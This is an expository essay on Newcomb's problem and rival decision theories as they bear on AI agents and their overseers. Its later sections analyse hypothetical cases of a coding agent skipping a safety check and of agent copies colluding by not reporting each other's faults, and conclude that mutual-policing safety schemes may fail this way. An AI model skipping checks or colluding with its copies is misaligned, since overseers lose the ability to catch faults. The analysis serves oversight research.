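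Decision theorists have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box.

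An agent that conditions on its choice treats the choice as evidence about the prediction:

E[money | one box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

E[money | two boxes] = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

An agent that intervenes on its choice leaves its beliefs about the prediction alone. If q is the probability that the million is in the box, then

E[money | do(one box)] = 1,000,000q

E[money | do(two boxes)] = 1,000,000q + 1,000

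Two-boxing is now better by $1,000, whatever q is. Causal decision theory uses these interventional expectations and so recommends two-boxing, while evidential decision theory uses the conditional expectations and recommends one-boxing.

### Deciding as intervening

An agent that conditions on its own choice can make absurd decisions. Suppose 30 per cent of people who visit a doctor are seriously ill, compared with 2 per cent of those who stay at home. Someone who conditioned on her choice would stay at home to reduce her chance of being ill. *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021) uses this kind of example to argue that a rational agent should evaluate each option with the do-operator.

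Pearl's slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will* separate two ways of looking at the same behaviour. Viewed as a "compelled act", it has causes that an observer can use to explain it. Viewed as a "free act", it is a decision, and the causal graph has no arrows into it. (Pearl elsewhere calls these an act and an action.) An overseer can learn about an agent's motives from what it does, but in Pearl's view the agent should never choose an action because of what the action would reveal about its motives.

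Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) argued that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is misplaced. Both sides can maximise expected utility by conditioning, but they condition on different events. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theorist conditions on taking one box, while the causal theorist conditions on an intervention that brings this about. Such an intervention is an exogenous cause of the choice that shares no causes with the prediction and has no effect on it, so it carries no information about whether the million is in the box. The two sides then disagree about whether deciding is an intervention, which is a matter of fact. Pearl and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock have both endorsed this approach, according to Schwarz's *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*.

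### Choices that are not interventions

An agent facing Newcomb's problem has little reason to believe that it is intervening. If it were, the predictor couldn't foresee its choice, yet she has foreseen 99 per cent of such choices. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes how a two-boxer might reply that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. On this view, the agent should plan as if it is really choosing, even though it probably isn't.

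Schwarz objects that the agent's disposition may fully determine what it does, and that the predictor may be wrong 1 per cent of the time only because her evidence is imperfect. In that case, nothing in the model could count as an intervention on the choice. Yet a robot whose program determines its behaviour still has decisions to make, and many people study decision theory to build such robots.

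If the agent's behaviour is partly random, the interventions may be the wrong kind to guide its choices. Suppose electrical noise occasionally makes a robot's arm reach for one box. The noise is independent of the robot's disposition, so it is an intervention in the technical sense. But the robot doesn't control the noise, and has no reason to evaluate its options by asking what would follow from a movement the noise caused.

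Treating choice as an intervention can also bring back the correlation it was supposed to remove. Schwarz imagines an agent that is unsure of the chances and considers two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, an intervention to smoke and the onset of cancer each have a 90 per cent chance, and on the second, each has a 10 per cent chance. The two events are independent under each hypothesis. Intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 50 to 90 per cent. The probability of cancer then rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, although smoking has no effect on cancer.

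Foreknowledge causes a similar problem. In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking causes low birthweight, and so does a genetic condition that is more dangerous for the baby. If she decides to smoke, the genetic condition becomes less likely, because smoking would explain the low birthweight. Conditioning on her own intervention therefore gives her a reason to smoke, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes.

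Schwarz's remedy does not use interventions. The agent lists hypotheses about how the outcome depends on its options, evaluates each option under every hypothesis, and averages the results, weighted by the probabilities it gave the hypotheses before choosing. This method applies even to a robot whose choice is fully determined. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more under both. The method is essentially the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s.

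Stern instead keeps interventions but requires that, for a choice to be genuine, the objective chances immediately before the agent decides must not favour any option. In Schwarz's example, an intervention to smoke would then have the same chance under both hypotheses, so it would no longer be evidence for either. Stern leaves open whether real choices meet this condition, but an AI agent whose training makes it one-box 99 per cent of the time clearly doesn't meet it.

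### Spohn's argument for one-boxing

Another defence of two-boxing allows the choice to have causes but relies on the agent's self-knowledge. The philosopher Ellery Eells supposed that a background factor influences both the prediction and the agent's beliefs and desires, which in turn produce its choice. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the background factor from its choice, so it should two-box even if it conditions on that choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, also argues that deliberation can bring the two theories into agreement, though not in every case.

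Stern points out that this defence fails if the predictor also considers whether the agent will follow through on its inclinations. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) excludes the defence by assuming that, in its version of the problem, nothing a participant knows while deliberating should change her probability that the prediction is correct given her choice.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, changes one feature of Eells's picture and reaches the opposite conclusion, although he had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. He suggests that the background factor is the decision itself, meaning the whole state of mind that ends in an intention. This state causes the choice, and it also causes the prediction because the predictor detects it.

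He develops the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make her feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks. If she decides at noon, she has no reason to drink, because the scan is already over. But if she firmly decides before midnight to drink, that decision causes both the payment and the drinking. She values $10,000 far more than a few hours of comfort, so she should decide before midnight to drink.

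Three stories about smoking show why Spohn regards this as causal decision theory. If smoking causes cancer, people have a reason not to smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining doesn't help. If the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by a route other than smoking, a rational person would try not to have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third story, because the decision to one-box causes both the act and the million. Every arrow in his graph runs forwards in time, and he still advises people with the gene to smoke if they want to.

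The argument requires the agent to have decided before the prediction. Spohn admits that this may be its weak point, because someone might first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. He replies that people often discover by reflection that they were already committed, just as they believed that no polar bears live in Africa before ever thinking about it. *When to take one box, when to take two* criticises a similar position for conflicting with the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. An agent that can still reconsider in front of the boxes will notice that taking both pays $1,000 more.

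Spohn's assumption is easier to accept for a trained AI agent than for a person. The agent's weights exist before it meets the boxes, an overseer can study them, and they later produce its choice. But if the agent can revise its plan in response to new arguments, its weights determine how it will reconsider rather than fixing its intention in advance, and the predictor must also foresee what it will then decide.

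### Moving the intervention to the policy

An agent that treats its choice as an intervention can place that intervention at different points in a causal graph. A forum post called *Decision theory* distinguished agents that imagine changing their action from agents that imagine changing their "innards", the circuitry between what they sense and what they do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) questioned whether treating an agent's action as an indivisible node would reliably identify the best action.

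Mechanised graphs, which have a separate node for the agent's policy, can represent both cuts. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use them to sort decision theories by which node an agent conditions or intervenes on. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the choice, and another runs from the policy to the rule that produces the prediction. Conditioning on the choice gives information about the policy, and therefore about the million. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from the policy, so the choice gives no such information. Intervening on the policy changes both the choice and the prediction:

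E[money | do(policy = one box)] = 990,000

E[money | do(policy = two boxes)] = 11,000

These figures assume that the predictor really responds to the policy. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which decision theory a policymaker should teach to a whole population. The answer depends on Δ, the amount by which teaching causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Causal decision theory makes people richer on average only if

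Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

Suppose the predictor relies on age, sex and education, which predict people's choices very accurately. Teaching people to one-box would not change these features or the predictions, so Δ would be 0 and the new one-boxers would each lose $1,000. If she instead reads each person's policy with 99 per cent accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and one-boxers are better off by $979,000. The two predictors could have identical track records. The same distinction applies between an overseer who judges an AI agent by the company that built it and one who tests the agent itself.

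### Six decision theories

Some theories that agree about Newcomb's problem disagree about two others. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor put in the million if she expected the agent to one-box on seeing it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a copy with identical source code.

When an agent has a copy, changing its policy can mean two things. A physical intervention changes the policy of only one machine. A "logical" intervention changes what the shared source code does wherever it runs, so it changes the policy of both. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, uses logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if an agent following it chooses a policy without first conditioning on what it has observed.

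| Decision theory | What the agent does in the graph | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the act and its observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
| Causal | Sets the act, given its observations | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defects |
| Updateful functional | Sets the act logically, given its observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
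| Updateless evidential | Conditions on the policy | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless causal | Sets the policy physically | One box | One box | Defects |
| Functional | Sets the policy logically | One box | One box | Cooperates |

An evidential agent one-boxes when the box is opaque and two-boxes when it is transparent. Once it can see the money, its choice tells it nothing more about what is in the box. The predictor foresees this, so the agent finds an empty box 99 per cent of the time and gets $11,000 on average. An agent that takes only the opaque box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, gets

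0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Evidential and causal agents would both commit to this policy beforehand if they could. An updateless agent follows it without having committed.

The theories need different kinds of evidence. An evidential agent needs only records of what happened to similar agents. A causal agent could learn from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments. An updateless causal agent could learn from one that randomly assigns policies. Functional decision theory would require an experiment on a logical variable, and nobody knows how to run one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that the theory hasn't solved how agents could learn what they need to know. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probable substitute, because it avoids this problem and gives the same answers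 except in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined.

Their graphs also show why some prediction problems are contradictory. Suppose the predictor in Transparent Newcomb tries to foresee the act, and the agent decides to one-box only if the million is missing. The predictor will then always be wrong, so she can't be 99 per cent accurate. In the graph, the act and the prediction affect each other, which creates a loop. If the prediction instead depends on the policy, the loop disappears, because the policy already specifies what the agent would do if the million were there and if it were missing.

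### Causation from the agent's standpoint

All these graphs assume that the choice can't cause the earlier prediction. Price disputes that this is a fact independent of who is asking. He and Menzies had earlier defined causes by what a free agent could bring about. In his view, the direction of causation comes from the standpoint of a deliberating agent, which treats some things as settled and others as depending on its choice. Usually it treats the past, but not the future, as settled. But if an agent in front of the boxes ought to regard the million as depending on its choice, then from its standpoint the choice causes the million. On this view, one-boxing is uncontroversial in any Newcomb problem that survives close examination.

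In her work on free will, the philosopher Jenann Ismael argues that the causes of a choice don't compel it, because causal claims describe what would happen under interventions, not a force that pushes events along. An agent can therefore accept that its choice has causes and still deliberate about it.

One objection is that Price's view seems to reverse the order of explanation. People want to know what causes what so that they can decide which correlations to act on. If causal direction depends on what an agent ought to infer when it deliberates, the agent can't use causal knowledge to decide which inferences to act on. Spohn, who also recommends one-boxing, calls backwards causation in Newcomb's problem absurd and takes care to avoid it.

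On Price's view, two people can also draw different causal arrows for the same events. The predictor can test whether the choice causes the money by filling the boxes and then using a coin to determine what the agent takes. The million will be in the box equally often whether the coin selects one box or two, so from her standpoint the choice doesn't cause the money. Price could reply that an agent whose act depends on a coin isn't deliberating, so the test is irrelevant to the agent's standpoint. Someone who analyses an AI agent's incentives has to consider both standpoints, because she needs the overseer's to work out what will happen and may need the agent's to predict what it will choose.

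### An agent that can read its own code

An AI agent might know its own program well enough to predict its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can make the agent reason wrongly about its other options. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero. It then can't calculate the expected value of taking the $10 by conditioning, because that would mean dividing by zero.

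An agent that uses logical proofs can make a worse mistake. Suppose its program searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

If this statement has a proof, an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property is provable. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

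More time to think doesn't help the agent, since a longer search makes it more likely to find the misleading proof. Searching for the shortest proofs first works in this simple case, but in a world that is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be the shortest. Uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It might then expect disaster if it went right, because it imagines itself malfunctioning. If this belief is why it always goes left, it will never discover its mistake.

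A more promising remedy is to make the agent occasionally try every action at random, so that it learns what each one leads to. These trials are interventions on the act, which limits what an agent facing a predictor can learn from them. Suppose an agent two-boxes 90 per cent of the time and one-boxes at random the other 10 per cent, and the predictor fills the box only for agents that mostly one-box. Every time the agent tries one-boxing, the box is empty. It correctly learns that departing from its policy once pays nothing, but not what a different policy would pay.

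An analyst using an influence diagram avoids the $5 mistake because she replaces the agent's policy from outside. She can therefore consider both options without contradiction, and she finds that an optimal agent takes the $10. But her conclusion doesn't describe an agent that reasons its way into taking the $5. An agent might similarly convince itself that asking its overseer for help would end badly, and so never ask.

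### Same diagram, different incentives

MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier incentive analysis assumed agents use causal decision theory, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives. The incentives can differ greatly when an overseer predicts what the agent will do.

Suppose an overseer decides each morning whether to give a coding agent a powerful tool, which is worth 100 points to the agent. In the afternoon, the agent can gain 1 point by skipping a safety check. The overseer has simulated the agent, and she gives it the tool if she predicts that it will do the check. Her predictions are right 95 per cent of the time.

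The agent's decision in the afternoon can't affect what she did in the morning, so the ordinary diagram has no path from that decision to the tool. By the graphical criterion, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on her prediction. A causal agent accordingly skips the check and averages 0.05 × 100 + 1 = 6 points. An evidential agent does the check, because doing it is favorable evidence about the tool, and averages 95. Both agents have the same diagram and utility, but only the evidential agent gives up a point because of the prediction.

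If the agent chooses a policy instead of an act, the analyst can represent the incentive by making the policy the decision node and drawing an arrow from it to the prediction. An agent with a policy of doing the check gets 95 points on average, but it would get 5 if the overseer treated it as she would an agent with a policy of skipping the check, so it has an instrumental control incentive on her prediction. The criterion still doesn't fit an evidential agent that chooses acts, because such an agent responds to a correlation and the criterion follows only directed paths.

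The other incentive concepts also depend on the decision theory. In Transparent Newcomb, the best policy takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, so the agent's choice responds to the prediction. A causal agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, so its choice doesn't respond to the prediction. Seeing into the box raises the highest achievable winnings from $990,000 to $990,010, so by definition this observation has value of information. Yet an evidential agent that sees into the box gets only $11,000. It would pay up to $979,000 to arrange in advance not to look, if the predictor knew about the arrangement.

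An overseer faces the opposite danger when agents are copies of each other. Suppose two copies of an agent review each other's work, and each can report the other's faults or stay silent. Each gets 3 points if both stay silent and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Causal agents both report, which is what the overseer wants. Evidential and functional agents both stay silent, because each treats its own choice as settling what the other will do. MacDermott and colleagues warn that safety proposals in which AI systems police one another may fail in this way. An agent that would behave well under a predictive overseer may therefore collude with its copy.

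### Which theory a trained agent follows

These differences can matter even if an AI agent has no explicit view about decision theory. The evolution strategy had none, but its selection of policies still depended on their effects on the supervisor who tested them.

A learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also takes such effects into account. It plays a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one, against a predictor who reads its policy. If the predictor is right with probability α, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing gains an average of 10 × (2α − 1) dollars from the opaque box and loses the $1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. Given full information about the rewards, the agent consistently found the best policy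 on both sides of this threshold.

Models that learn from records of behaviour may tend to reason evidentially. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases its theory of embedded agents on an evidential rule, partly because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions, and partly because evidential agents can cooperate in ways that causal agents can't. A designer who wants copies of an agent to monitor each other might count this extra cooperation as a disadvantage.

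Designers can also try to train a system to treat its outputs as interventions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires this of a proposed system that forecasts without pursuing goals. Suppose the system usually reports a low risk of flooding when the dams are in good repair. If it treated its own low report as evidence, it would conclude that the dams were sound. Under the requirement, setting the report to "low" may change its forecast of how many residents will leave, but must not change its estimate of the dams' condition. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this with simple training examples in which a prediction affects what happens next.

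*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) adds that conditioning and intervening give different answers only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. If someone outside gives it a hypothetical report, the two answers are the same. A predictor with a more detailed model of how it works therefore has more opportunity to confuse what its answers reveal with what they cause.
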